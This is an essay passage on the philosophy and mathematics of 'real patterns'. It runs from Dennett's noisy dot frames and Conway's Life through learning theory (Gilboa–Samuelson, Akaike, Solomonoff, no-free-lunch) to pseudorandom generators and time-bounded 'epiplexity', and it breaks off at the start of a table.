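Dennett's reply depends on a distinction between real patterns and imagined ones, and *Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) offers a test. Dennett prints six frames, each made of 900 black and white dots. The same program produced every frame by printing rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black with ten white, which gives five vertical black bars. The program then added a different amount of noise to most of the frames by changing some dots at random.

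The simplest way to send someone a frame is to state the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. Dennett calls this the bit map. Another way is to describe the bars and then list the dots that do not fit. By his test, a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description.

The saving depends on the noise. If a fraction p of the dots are wrong, an efficient code needs about 900 × H(p) bits to identify them, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This formula gives the following lengths for Dennett's frames.

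| Frame | Noise | Average number of wrong dots | Bits needed to identify them |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 73 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 422 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 730 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 823 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 900 |

Describing the bars takes perhaps another 40 bits. The bars therefore shorten the description of frame D enormously and that of frame E only slightly. They do not help with frame F, which looks like pure noise. Dennett declines to say that F contains a hidden pattern, even though the same program made it.

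The choice of code matters here too. Listing the wrong dots by number takes about ten bits per dot, so at 10% noise the list would already be as long as the bit map. The sender also can't get around this by sending just the letter "F", because the receiver would need a system of names for every possible frame, and most of those names would be about 900 bits long.

The test separates the existence of a pattern from anyone's ability to notice it. People see the bars at once because human eyes are good at detecting edges. Each hexadecimal digit stands for four bits, so if someone converted the 900 bits of frame B into hexadecimal, the digits would not line up with the runs of ten, and a reader would probably notice nothing. Creatures with other senses might see patterns that people miss. But the number of bits that could be saved would be the same for all of them, and for the demon.

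### Gliders and chess players

Dennett's main example is Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is on or off and has eight neighbours. At each step, a cell stays as it is if exactly two neighbours are on, is on if exactly three are, and is off otherwise. Anyone who applies this rule can predict every later state of the grid perfectly, so the game is a small version of Laplace's world.

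Some arrangements of cells behave like objects. A "glider" is a group of five cells that recovers its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. An "eater" can destroy a glider in four steps and then return to its original shape. People who know these patterns can often predict what will happen without applying the rule to each cell, though stray debris can make the prediction wrong. Researchers have since trained neural networks on the game and looked for signs that the networks learn about gliders.

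Enthusiasts have shown that gliders and eaters can serve as the parts of a general-purpose computer. One estimate puts a self-reproducing machine of this kind at 10^13 cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres wide if each cell measured a millimetre. Dennett imagines such a machine playing chess against itself. To predict its next move from the rule, someone would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. That is about 10^18 updates, which would take a computer some thirty years at a billion updates a second. Someone who recognises the chess game can make a prediction in minutes by looking for White's best move, though the prediction may fail if the machine plays badly.

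This example does not fit the compression test very well. The starting position and the rule already give a short description of a grid's whole history, without reference to gliders. Knowing about gliders may help someone describe the starting position if it contains many of them. But every fact about how gliders move follows from the rule, so adding those facts makes the description longer. These facts greatly reduce the computation needed to predict the grid, but the demon has no need to reduce it. Counting only bits therefore cannot explain why gliders are so useful.

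### When two observers choose different patterns

Dennett does consider how much work a pattern takes to use when he asks which one an observer should choose. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses the plain bars of frame E and allows for frequent errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones regards as noise, so his pattern is more complicated but is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown says Jones's pattern is a mere appearance, and Jones replies that he is getting rich by betting on it.

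Suppose each bet pays a dollar for a correct prediction and costs a dollar for a wrong one. Jones is right 67% of the time and gains 34 cents per bet on average, while Brown gains 90 cents. If Brown needs more than about 2.6 times as long to work out each prediction, Jones earns more per hour. Both patterns are real by Dennett's test, and which one is better to use depends on how fast Jones and Brown can calculate and how much they lose when they are wrong. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would use Brown's pattern, because the extra calculation would take it no time.

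Dennett thinks evolution and culture have made many such choices for people and animals in advance. In an example he borrows from the philosopher William Wimsatt, an insect-eating bird tracks individual insects, while an anteater treats an ant-infested area as a single source of food. Scientists make similar choices when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's for everyday engineering.

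Dennett also describes two people who explain the behaviour of a woman called Ella by attributing somewhat different beliefs and desires to her. They usually make the same predictions. When they disagree, sometimes one is right and sometimes the other, with no regularity that either could use to improve. Dennett argues that both accounts could be equally good in the long run and that no deeper fact would make one of them the true description of her beliefs. The demon could predict Ella better than either person by following her particles, but its calculations would not show which of them had been right about what she believed.

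### Later criteria for real patterns

In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter definition of a real pattern, so that a pattern's reality would not depend on how much noise an observer will tolerate. As Suñé and Martínez explain in *Real patterns and indispensability*, a real pattern must support predictions about unobserved cases. It must also carry information about some data in a form with less "logical depth" than the bit map, where logical depth is the number of steps that the shortest program needs to produce its output. And no physically possible device must be able to derive the same data from another real pattern of lower logical depth.

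The definition refers to physically possible devices because it is meant to cover any observer that the laws of physics allow, not just humans. It also considers how much computation is needed, which Dennett's test leaves out. Temperature seems to meet the definition, since following the molecules takes far more steps and so cannot make temperature redundant.

The definition gives no special authority to a demon outside the universe. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman explains that the definition mentions perspectives because the agents who use scientific theories are part of the world and cannot fully describe themselves in their models. He also points out that scientists can check temperature in independent ways because it appears in many settings besides gases, whereas gliders appear only on the grid. He concludes that anyone who ignores patterns like these misses a real feature of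 the world. Wallace (2024) more cautiously argues that real patterns only partly explain how physicists can describe the same world as particles at one scale and as continuous matter at another.

Suñé and Martínez show that Ladyman and Ross's definition of a real pattern is too broad. They join three random strings of 200 megabytes each and write the result out twice to make a 1,200-megabyte dataset, D. The shortest program for D needs about 600 megabytes, since it has to contain each random string once. The first random string, A1, is a real pattern because it occurs twice, and a program that receives A1 as input needs only about 400 more megabytes to produce D. Now let Q be A1 followed by 200 megabytes of irrelevant noise. A program that receives Q also needs only about 400 more megabytes. No string much shorter than 600 megabytes contains everything needed to produce D, so the definition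 doesn't exclude Q, and Q counts as a real pattern despite the noise.

Their own definition uses conditional Kolmogorov complexity, written K(D|P), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs D when it receives P as input. A pattern Q is dispensable if there is another pattern P such that

K(D|P, Q) = K(D|P) and K(P) < K(Q).

P is simpler than Q, and anyone who has P gains nothing from Q. A1 makes the padded string dispensable. A pattern is real if it carries information about some dataset and is not dispensable for that dataset.

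This definition has two weaknesses here. Anyone can make a random string count as a real pattern by writing it out twice and calling the result a dataset. Suñé and Martínez therefore require data that come from the world, but they leave open exactly which data qualify. Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, so the definition suits an unlimited reasoner better than a person or a computer. Suñé and Martínez note that logical depth could replace Kolmogorov complexity.

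Dennett treats high-level models as compressed versions of a system's fine-grained behaviour. In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns*, Tyler Millhouse (2021) questions whether compression explains the success of these models, and argues that the practice of data scientists undermines Dennett's interpretation. For example, someone who knows the pressure, volume and temperature of the litre of air would still need most of the 5 × 10^24 bits to specify where each molecule is and how fast it is moving. The three numbers summarise the gas's large-scale behaviour very well, but they are a poor compression of the molecular list. Ladyman accepts that patterns in science usually lose information in this way, but the compression test provides no way to decide which information is worth keeping. Millhouse proposes an additional condition on the link between the levels, under which a system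 clearly has a pattern if a short program can translate its physical states into the states of the high-level model.

In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) doubts that any criterion can work. Any set of measurements is the sum of any chosen pattern and a remainder, and scientists often find several useful patterns in the same measurements. The sea surface is about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the Earth rotates. It is also about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because of uneven gravity, and 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end. Someone who studies one of these patterns treats the others as noise. Astronomers who recorded the spectra of stars ignored the marks left by ozone in the Earth's atmosphere, but a later researcher used those marks to study how ozone levels had changed.

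McAllister argues that scientists cannot use successful prediction to tell real patterns from false ones. If a pattern fits new data less well than old data, they have learned only that its noise level is higher than they thought, and any cut-off for acceptable noise would be arbitrary. He concludes that all patterns are real and that scientists choose among them to suit their own interests. If he is right, simple patterns are no more real than complex ones, and the preference for them comes entirely from reasoners.

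His examples show only that one dataset can contain many real patterns, each with its own cause, not that every way of dividing up the numbers corresponds to a cause. A woman with £7 in her purse has £100 minus £93, but it does not follow that anyone gave her £100. The cut-off also need not be arbitrary. In Dennett's frames, for example, knowing about the bars stops helping at 50% noise.

Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, argues that whether a description compresses the data, and by how much, is a mathematical fact. Which compression is suitable depends on the goals and limits of the agent, who has to weigh lost detail, accuracy and the amount of computation. He illustrates the mathematical part with a two-part code for the string 0110111001101110, counting one bit for each symbol in the repeated unit and one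 for each error. The best of his three models repeats "01101111" twice and takes 8 + 2 = 10 bits. A model he does not list, "01101110" repeated twice, takes only 8, so a reasoner can calculate every total correctly and still miss the best model.

Gładziejewski also changes where the patterns are found, suggesting that brains extract them from the stream of signals that reaches the senses. If a computer fed a brain in a vat exactly the same signals that an ordinary brain receives, both brains would find the same patterns, though the source of the patterns would be quite different. By the same reasoning, a machine with very different sensors might find different patterns in the same room.

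### From demons to finite reasoners

Imagining a reasoner with unlimited computing power helps to separate the question of whether a pattern is real from the question of whether a reasoner needs it to make predictions. Such a reasoner could predict the behavior of a gas without using temperature, even if temperature is a real pattern, so its success alone would not show that temperature is unreal. Thought experiments of this kind can expose a bad inference, but finding out how many equally good sets of patterns an actual gas, cell or economy contains requires studying those systems.

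The demon is also a poor model of a very powerful computer. The computer that would need three million years to follow a litre of air for one second would still need three years if it were a million times faster. Dennett notes that predictions from physics beat those based on beliefs and desires, but usually require an impractical amount of computation. The demon has unlimited computing power, so its choices cannot show how much a reasoner would need before it stopped describing things in terms of temperature or beliefs. Stephen Wolfram goes further and argues that the limits of observers help to determine even the basic laws of physics they find. To test any claim about limited reasoners, one has to set specific limits on the reasoner's data, memory and computing steps, and then see which descriptions it can use within them.

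## Learning theory for reasoners without computing limits

Unlike Laplace's demon, which knows the complete state of the world, a reasoner with the same computing power but only a short record of observations has to guess which of the many theories that fit the record is true. In *Preferring Simplicity*, Gilboa and Samuelson (2009) argue that such a reasoner should still prefer simple theories, even with no limit on its computing power or memory.

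In their first example, Sally and Lisa check whether a bus runs in six successive 12-hour periods. Writing 1 when it runs and 0 when it does not, they get 010101. Sally picks the simplest theory she can find that fits, that the bus runs every second period, and predicts 010101 for the next six. Lisa, who cares only about fit, picks the theory that the record follows the binary digits of 43/128. This number equals 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + 1/128, so its digits after the point are 0101011 followed by zeros, and Lisa predicts 100000.

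Every number from 42/128 up to but not including 44/128 starts with the same six binary digits. The seventh digit is 0 in the lower half of that range and 1 in the upper half. Fit alone therefore gives Lisa no reason to expect a bus in the seventh period or to expect none. Sally's theory of endless alternation is the binary expansion of 1/3, which is also in that range.

### The prediction game

Gilboa and Samuelson turn the example into a game. In each period an agent predicts whether the next observation will be 0 or 1, scoring 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and tries to maximise its long-run average score. A theory is a rule that turns any record of past observations into a prediction, and one such rule generates the observations. At first Gilboa and Samuelson assume that this rule involves no chance, that the candidate theories can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and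 that every finite record fits at least one candidate. The set of all computer programs that always produce an answer meets these conditions.

An agent that judges theories only by fit discards those that contradict the record and picks any of the rest, without favouring those that predict 0 or those that predict 1. However long the record, some of the remaining theories predict that 0 comes next and others predict 1. The agent therefore predicts no better than a coin toss, and its average score is 0.5. Even if it picks the true theory, it will probably switch in the next period to another that fits equally well.

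An agent that also ranks theories by simplicity always predicts with the simplest theory not yet refuted. Suppose the true theory is number 1,000 in its ranking. Each wrong prediction refutes the theory that produced it, so the agent can make at most 999 mistakes, and its average score approaches 1. This enumeration argument works whenever only finitely many theories rank ahead of the true one.

Gilboa and Samuelson also consider an agent that has no ranking but keeps each theory until it fails. This agent can do badly if its way of picking replacements never reaches the true theory. For example, a resource may have run out for good while the agent keeps adopting theories that predict it will reappear exactly once. If the agent gives every surviving theory a fixed positive weight when choosing a replacement, it also reaches an average of 1. The agent needs to keep a theory that works and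 be sure to try the true one eventually, and a ranking is one way to do both.

A ranking can also hurt the agent. If the process that generates the observations could compute the agent's next prediction and always produce the opposite, the agent would score 0. Gilboa and Samuelson call such an environment a "simplicity trap". To protect the agent, they have it guess at random whenever its average score falls slightly below 0.5. In the long run it then does at least as well as the agent that considers only fit, and its average still reaches 1 if the true theory is among its candidates.

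Choosing theories only by fit is even less attractive when the data are noisy. Suppose each observation has a 10% chance of being the opposite of what the true theory predicts, so no agent can expect to score above 0.9. The true theory then disagrees with about a tenth of the observations, while some other theory always fits perfectly by treating the errors as part of the pattern. An agent that always chooses the best-fitting theory will therefore reject the true one and keep switching from one theory to another.

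Gilboa and Samuelson's agent instead sets a threshold slightly below 90% accuracy and uses the simplest theory that has met it so far. This rule alone could leave the agent with a score of 0.1, because each of a group of simple theories could fail whenever the agent uses it and regain its accuracy while the agent uses the others. The agent therefore also requires that a theory has fitted well for a long time. As it tightens both requirements, its score approaches 0.9. It does not need to know the error rate in advance, because constant switching between theories is a sign that its accuracy threshold is too high.

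### Any suitable ranking will do

The main objection to the enumeration argument is that it does not depend on what people mean by simplicity. If the agent lists programs by length and then reverses the order of the first billion, it prefers the longest programs among that billion but still makes only finitely many mistakes. Gilboa and Samuelson accept that their result singles out no particular measure of simplicity, and they say the ranking could equally reflect prior probabilities, aesthetic taste or social norms.

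They made this concession the main point when they published the work in a journal as *Subjectivity in inductive inference* (2012). The new title does not mention simplicity, and the results concern any "discriminating subjective order", a ranking in which only finitely many theories are at or above any given one. The paper's 2011 manuscript no longer includes the bus example and treats simplicity as one possible source of such an order. It also describes a ranking that fails, which always prefers the theory that predicts a 1 sooner. If the observations are all 0s, infinitely many theories rank ahead of the true one, and the agent predicts 1 forever and scores 0.

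Any ranking that works must still favour short programs in a weak sense. Only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, so the ranking must eventually run out of short programs and move on to longer ones. But it can favour long programs for the first billion billion places, so this preference is much weaker than what scientists mean by preferring simple theories.

The choice of ranking also affects how many mistakes the agent makes. There are about 10^30 programs shorter than 100 bits, and an agent that tries them in order of length could make nearly that many mistakes before it reaches a true theory of 100 bits, while with another ranking it might make three. An agent with unlimited computing power still needs a ranking because the data do not single out one theory, so the reasoner-side account cannot explain that need. The world-side account gains support only if an agent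 finds the truth sooner by ranking theories by simplicity than by using other rankings, which the proof does not cover.

### Overfitting and the Akaike criterion

Overfitting is the everyday version of Lisa's problem. Suppose y equals x, and someone measures y at x = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 with an instrument whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. The readings are 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 and 6. A polynomial of degree five has six adjustable coefficients, so one passes exactly through all six points. The best-fitting straight line, y = 0.89x + 0.4, misses every point, by as much as 1.2.

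| Model | Coefficients | Sum of squared errors on the readings | Akaike score (lower is better) | Prediction at x = 7 (true value 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 17.5 | 19.5 | 3.5 |
| Straight line | 2 | 3.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| Degree-five polynomial | 6 | 0 | 12.0 | 35 |

The polynomial fits the instrument's errors as well as the pattern. It is also less accurate than the line between some of the measured points. For example, at x = 5.5 it predicts 3.7, while the line predicts 5.3.

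The Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed a way to correct for this in the 1970s. His criterion gives each model the score

AIC = 2k − 2 log L,

where k is the number of adjustable parameters and L is the probability (or probability density) that the fitted model gives to the data. Gilboa and Samuelson print a version with twice this penalty for each parameter. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, then −2 log L is the sum of squared errors plus a constant that is the same for every model. The table leaves out that constant. The criterion does not simply favour the fewest parameters, since the constant model has the worst score of the three.

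The penalty of 2 per parameter corrects for overfitting. Let σ be the standard deviation of the errors. On average, a coefficient that the true curve does not need lowers the sum of squared errors on the existing readings by σ², because the model fits their errors. It raises the sum on a fresh set of readings at the same points by σ², because those readings have different errors. The sum on the existing readings therefore underestimates the sum on fresh readings by 2σ² per coefficient, and the penalty adds this amount back.

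For a model that contains the true curve and has k coefficients fitted to n readings, the expected squared error on a new reading at one of the same points, averaged over the points, is

σ²(1 + k/n).

With 6 readings and σ = 1, this is 1.33 for the line and 2.00 for the polynomial. With 60 readings it is 1.03 and 1.10, and with 6,000 the difference is less than 0.001. The line's advantage is 4σ²/n, which does not depend on computing power. It shrinks as data accumulate and disappears if the readings contain no errors, because the degree-five polynomial through six points on a line is the line itself.

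The same arithmetic supports Grünwald's advice to prefer simple models for small samples even when the source of the data is complex. Suppose the true curve is a polynomial of degree five and the typical gap between it and the nearest straight line is 0.1. The line then has an extra squared error of 0.01 that no amount of data can remove. The polynomial becomes the better choice only when 4/n falls below 0.01, which takes more than 400 readings. With 100 readings, a reasoner choosing between the two fitted curves should use the line, even if it has unlimited computing power and knows the truth is curved. Gilboa and Schmeidler likewise argue that a sensible criterion combines fit with simplicity or some other prior preference. Simpler models also often win contests on real data.

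Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical analysis of machine learning, extends the argument to tasks such as deciding whether a picture shows a cat. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, sets computing limits aside and finds a qualified case for simplicity. The learner has a class of possible rules and picks the one that makes the fewest errors on a set of examples. If the class has 1,000 rules and the learner sees 1,000 randomly drawn examples, a standard bound gives at least a 95% chance that every rule's error rate on the examples is within about 7 percentage points of its true error rate. For a class of 2^100 rules, the margin is 19 points. With 100,000 examples, the margins shrink to 0.7 and 1.9 points.

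For infinite classes, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension replaces the number of rules. It is the size of the largest set of examples that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines that divide a plane in two can do this for some sets of three points but no set of four, so their dimension is 3.

These guarantees depend on how varied the class is, so a class of a thousand bizarre rules can have the same guarantee as a class of a thousand elegant ones. They also compare the chosen rule only with the best rule in the class, so a learner with a small class of bad rules will still choose a bad one. Sterkenburg concludes that a learner should keep the class simple only as far as its prior knowledge allows.

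### Solomonoff's weighting of programs

A reasoner with unlimited computing power need not choose a single theory. It can average the predictions of all of them, but then it has to decide how much weight each one gets. Ray Solomonoff proposed an answer in 1964. Imagine feeding random bits to a general-purpose computer as its program. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so the probability that the output begins with the string x is

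Q(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum covers every program p that makes the computer print x, possibly followed by more, and that has no superfluous bits at the end. The predicted probability that the next bit is b is Q(xb)/Q(x). If the shortest program for the alternating bus takes 20 bits and the shortest for the digits of 43/128 takes 30, the first contributes 2^10, or about a thousand, times as much as the second.

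Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, shows why weighted averages of this kind predict well. If a hypothesis has weight w, the average assigns any record at least w times the probability that the hypothesis assigns it. Let the loss on each observation be −log₂ of the probability the predictor assigned to it. Then the average's total loss exceeds the hypothesis's by at most −log₂ w, however long the record.

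If the true theory involves no chance and has weight 2^(−100), the average loses at most 100 bits in total. Whenever it gives the actual outcome a probability of one half or less, it loses at least one bit, so this can happen at most 100 times. An agent that tries programs one by one in order of length could make about 10^30 mistakes on the same data.

Some computer scientists have taken Solomonoff's theory to justify Occam's razor. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) reconstructs their argument. The argument is that Solomonoff's predictors favour data that a computer can compress, and they converge on the truth in essentially every case, so a preference for simplicity leads to the truth. The claim about convergence assumes that a computer could at least approximate the probabilities of the process that generates the data.

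Sterkenburg then uses a theorem by Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter. It shows that the predictors Solomonoff's method yields for different general-purpose computers are exactly those obtained by giving a positive weight to every hypothesis that a computer can approximate, using weights that a computer can also approximate. The argument for Occam's razor then amounts to saying that a predictor that assumes the data come from a process that a computer can approximate is reliable if they do. The proof of reliability requires every such hypothesis to have some weight, but it does not require shorter programs to have more.

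A defender can reply that infinitely many positive weights can add up to a finite total only if they shrink toward zero, so most long programs must get very little weight. Gilboa and Samuelson's rankings contain the same weak preference for simplicity. This preference does not determine which hypotheses come first, because program length depends on the choice of computer, as in Kolmogorov complexity, and on some computers Lisa's theory would have a shorter program than Sally's. Sterkenburg (2026) finds no reason within Solomonoff's theory to prefer one computer to another.

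No program can calculate Solomonoff's predictions exactly, and any method a real computer can run loses the guarantee. Neth (2023), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that two standard defences conflict. Defenders say that the choice of computer matters less as data accumulate and that people can use computable approximations, but different approximations do not always converge on the same predictions. An unlimited reasoner escapes this dilemma because it needs no approximations, but with only six observations of a bus, it would still need a reason to choose one computer over another.

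Even an unlimited reasoner depends on the world being less powerful than it is. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. For any such method, a program can run the method and always print the bit to which it assigns the lower probability. The method then never learns to predict the program's output. According to Sterkenburg, the same construction defeats more powerful predictors if the process that generates the data is equally powerful.

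### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, seem to imply that no method of learning is better than another. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with someone who predicts each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. Three breakfasts, each tasty or not, have eight possible histories. A method specifies a guess for each of the seven records of past breakfasts that the person might have before a prediction, including the empty record, so there are 2^7 = 128 methods. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three others and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over the eight histories, every method is therefore right half the time.

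Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Data scientists often choose the model that best predicts held-back data, but on his interpretation, choosing the one that predicts those data worst would be equally justified. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the averaging. Giving all eight histories the same probability amounts to assuming that each morning's oatmeal is decided by an independent toss of a fair coin. Past mornings then provide no information about the next one, so the theorem compares learning algorithms under an assumption that makes learning impossible.

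Equal weights also give most of the probability to worlds without structure. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of any given length have a description more than ten bits shorter than themselves. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that the learning problems people care about, unlike most strings, share a lot of structure, and that neural networks have biases that suit it. Experiments on networks can test the second claim.

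The theorems imply that no method works in every world. Someone who always expects good oatmeal after bad and bad after good does well if good and bad mornings alternate, but badly if every morning is the same. If a method keeps beating chance by a wide margin, the world must contain some regularity that suits it, but the theorems do not require that regularity to be simple by human standards or the world to have a short description.

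They also leave room for good reasons to prefer one method to another. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods take a class of rules as input along with the data. For any suitable class, learning theory can show that picking the rule with the fewest errors is better than picking the one with the most. People still have to defend their choice of class, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald think they can do this case by case, without a general principle that nature is favorable to learning. Similarly, in Norton's view, knowledge of the forces behind the tides justifies using waves to describe them.

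Gilboa and Samuelson's result is compatible with these theorems. Averaged over all 2^20 possible histories of 20 periods, Sally and Lisa would both be right half the time. Sally has an advantage because Gilboa and Samuelson let the game run forever and assume that the true theory is somewhere on a numbered list. An endless series of fair coin tosses has zero probability of matching a theory on such a list. Sally's advantage therefore requires a world with a pattern she can eventually find, though it doesn't require limits on computing.

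## Complexity theory for reasoners with computing limits

Sally finds the pattern in the bus timetable because she can run every program on her list for as long as it takes. A reasoner limited to a fixed number of computing steps may never find a pattern, even one with a very short description. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, provides examples of such patterns and ways to measure the structure that a reasoner who misses them can still find.

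### A million bits from a short seed

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one. One common design treats the seed as a secret key and encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Finzi and colleagues mention that Jax, a machine learning library, produces its random numbers this way. If the seed is 256 bits long and each encrypted number also takes up 256 bits, the generator can produce a million bits by encrypting the first 3,907 numbers.

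An unlimited reasoner who knows the generator can run it on all 2^256 seeds and check whether any output matches the string. Only about one in 2^999,744 million-bit strings is an output of the generator, so a match would be overwhelming evidence that the string came from it. The reasoner could then specify the string with its 256-bit seed. A computer that tried 10^18 seeds a second would need about 4 × 10^51 years to try them all.

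For a generator G with seeds of k bits, cryptographers require that every efficient test D, which reads a string and outputs 0 or 1, satisfies

|Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1]| ≤ ε(k),

where s is a random seed, u is a string of fair coin tosses, and ε(k) shrinks faster than 1 over any fixed power of k. "Efficient" means that the test runs in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that an equivalent requirement is that no efficient method predicts the next bit noticeably better than a coin toss. The requirement also covers tests that nobody designed as tests. If a standard sorting program ran measurably slower on bits from the generator than on coin tosses, timing it would expose the generator.

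A polynomial-time reasoner therefore sees nearly a million random bits and nothing to learn, while an unlimited reasoner sees 256 bits and a rule, as the joint account predicts. The bounded reasoner cannot find the seed, but if it were told the seed, it could use this short description to reproduce the whole string quickly.

The example rests on the unproved assumption that one-way functions exist. A computer can evaluate such a function quickly, but no efficient method can reverse it on more than a negligible fraction of random inputs. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby showed in 1999 how to build a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function. Modern cryptography depends on the same assumption, and proving it would show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. If the assumption is false, then for every generator there is an efficient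 test that can distinguish its output from random bits.

Polynomial time describes how running time grows with seed length, so it has no strict meaning for a single length. The theorems concern families of generators with ever longer seeds. The claim about 256 bits is a practical judgement that no feasible computer will find a shortcut. Cryptographers have also proposed constructions with smaller gaps, in which an attacker needs roughly the square of the honest user's effort. Finzi and colleagues think such gaps are probably relevant to machine learning too, though their own theorems concern the gap between polynomial and larger running times.

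### Levin's measure

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it treats the million bits as simple. Levin's measure, which counts running time as well as length, might seem to fix this. It is

Kt(x) = min{|p| + log₂ t : program p outputs x within t steps}.

Suppose the generator's program is 2,000 bits long and runs for 2^27 steps. With a 256-bit seed, its output scores 2,000 + 256 + 27 = 2,283 on Levin's measure, which adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the length of the program and its seed. A typical million-bit string scores about 1,000,020, because the best program for it contains the string and prints it. The generator's output is therefore still very simple by Levin's measure, and Finzi and colleagues point out that it is also simple when measured by the shortest program that finishes within a fixed time limit. All of these measures assume that somebody already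 has the best program.

The logarithm in Levin's measure is connected to search. Suppose a reasoner runs all programs side by side and gives each program of ℓ bits a share 2^(−ℓ) of its time. It finishes a program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps after roughly 2^ℓ × t steps, which is 2 to the power of that program's score. For the generator's output, that is about 2^2,283 steps. No computer could finish such a search, even though a score of 2,283 is low compared with a million.

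### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi and colleagues start instead from the two-part code, which divides a description into a model and whatever the model leaves unexplained, and add a time limit to the model. A model P is a program that must do two things within T steps. It must state the probability of any string that someone gives it, and it must be able to produce random strings with those probabilities. For a source of data X, let P* be the model that minimises

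|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and E is the average over what the source produces. If two models tie, the shorter one wins. The epiplexity of the source is S_T(X) = |P*|, the length of the best model. Its time-bounded entropy is H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], the average number of bits that the best model leaves unexplained. Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", thus measures the structure that a reasoner with budget T can use, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it.

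The table applies these definitions to three sources of a million bits, assuming again that the generator's program takes 2,000 bits.

| Source | Unlimited reasoner: model, unexplained | Bounded reasoner: model, unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 0101… or 1010…, equally likely | a few dozen bits, 1 bit | a few dozen bits, 1 bit |
| Fair coin tosses | a few dozen bits, 1,000,000 bits | a few dozen bits, 1,000,000 bits |
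| Generator with a random 256-bit seed | about 2,000 bits, 256 bits | a few dozen bits, almost 1,000,000 bits |

The bounded reasoner cannot use the generator itself as its model, even if it knows the program. Running the generator easily produces strings with the right probabilities. But to state the probability of a given string, the reasoner would have to determine whether any seed yields that string, and this search takes more computation than the reasoner can do.

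The theorem behind the last row covers any pseudorandom generator that stretches k bits to n bits. For polynomial-time models,

n − 2 − nε(k) < H(G) ≤ n + c and S(G) ≤ c + nε(k),

where c is a small constant. If n is a million and no efficient test has an advantage above one in a billion, then nε(k) is 0.001. The best efficient model saves barely two bits out of a million on average.

The proof turns any successful model into a test. Suppose an efficient model P describes some strings in at least t bits fewer than their full length n, so it gives each of them a probability of at least 2^(−(n−t)). Probabilities add up to 1, so there are at most 2^(n−t) such strings, a fraction 2^(−t) of the total. Coin tosses therefore produce one with probability at most 2^(−t). Checking whether P saves t bits on a string is an efficient test, so the generator can produce such strings only slightly more often,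 with probability at most 2^(−t) + ε(k). Adding up these bounds for all t from 1 to n limits the average saving to about 1 + nε(k) bits. A longer model helps only if it saves more bits than it adds, so the best model is short.

A fixed program can therefore create apparent randomness, turning a seed with 256 bits of time-bounded entropy into an output with almost a million. But for a reasoner with unlimited computing power, running a program on data can never add more information than the program contains, apart from a small constant.

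Both quantities describe a source, not a single string. If a source always produced the same output of the generator, the best model would be a short program with the seed built in, because the definition does not count the work of finding a model. Applying a time limit to individual strings also fails for another reason. An older measure, sophistication, is the length of the model part of a near-optimal description of a single string. Finzi and colleagues show that with a time limit this length is always tiny, because a short program that runs any other program and stops it after a fixed time can serve as the "model" for every string. All the information then moves into the rest of the description.

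The theorem on generators shows that a source can have almost no epiplexity. Proving that a source has a lot is harder. Under the same cryptographic assumption, Finzi and colleagues prove that there are sources of n bits whose epiplexity grows at least in proportion to log n. Even when n is a million, log n is only about 20. They prove this by counting short programs, without identifying a particular source. Their much larger figures for text and images are estimates from trained networks.

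Computing limits also make the order of data matter. If a file lists two large primes and then their product, a reader can predict the product exactly by multiplying the primes. If the product comes first, it determines the primes that follow, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them on an ordinary computer. A reasoner with unlimited computation finds the same total information in either order. For one-way functions that rearrange the n-bit strings, Finzi and colleagues prove that time-bounded entropy is higher in the hard order than in the easy one, by more than any fixed multiple of log n. They also prove that if an efficient model predicts the easy direction well, its predictions in the two directions must together violate Bayes' theorem.

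### When less computing needs a longer description

Epiplexity can explain why gliders are useful in the Game of Life, which Dennett's compression test could not do because the game's rule already implies everything about them. In an example with invented figures, a reasoner must predict 10,000 cells many steps ahead from the starting position and has three possible models.

| Model | Length in bits | Steps to run | Bits left unexplained | Total |
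|---|---|---|---|---|
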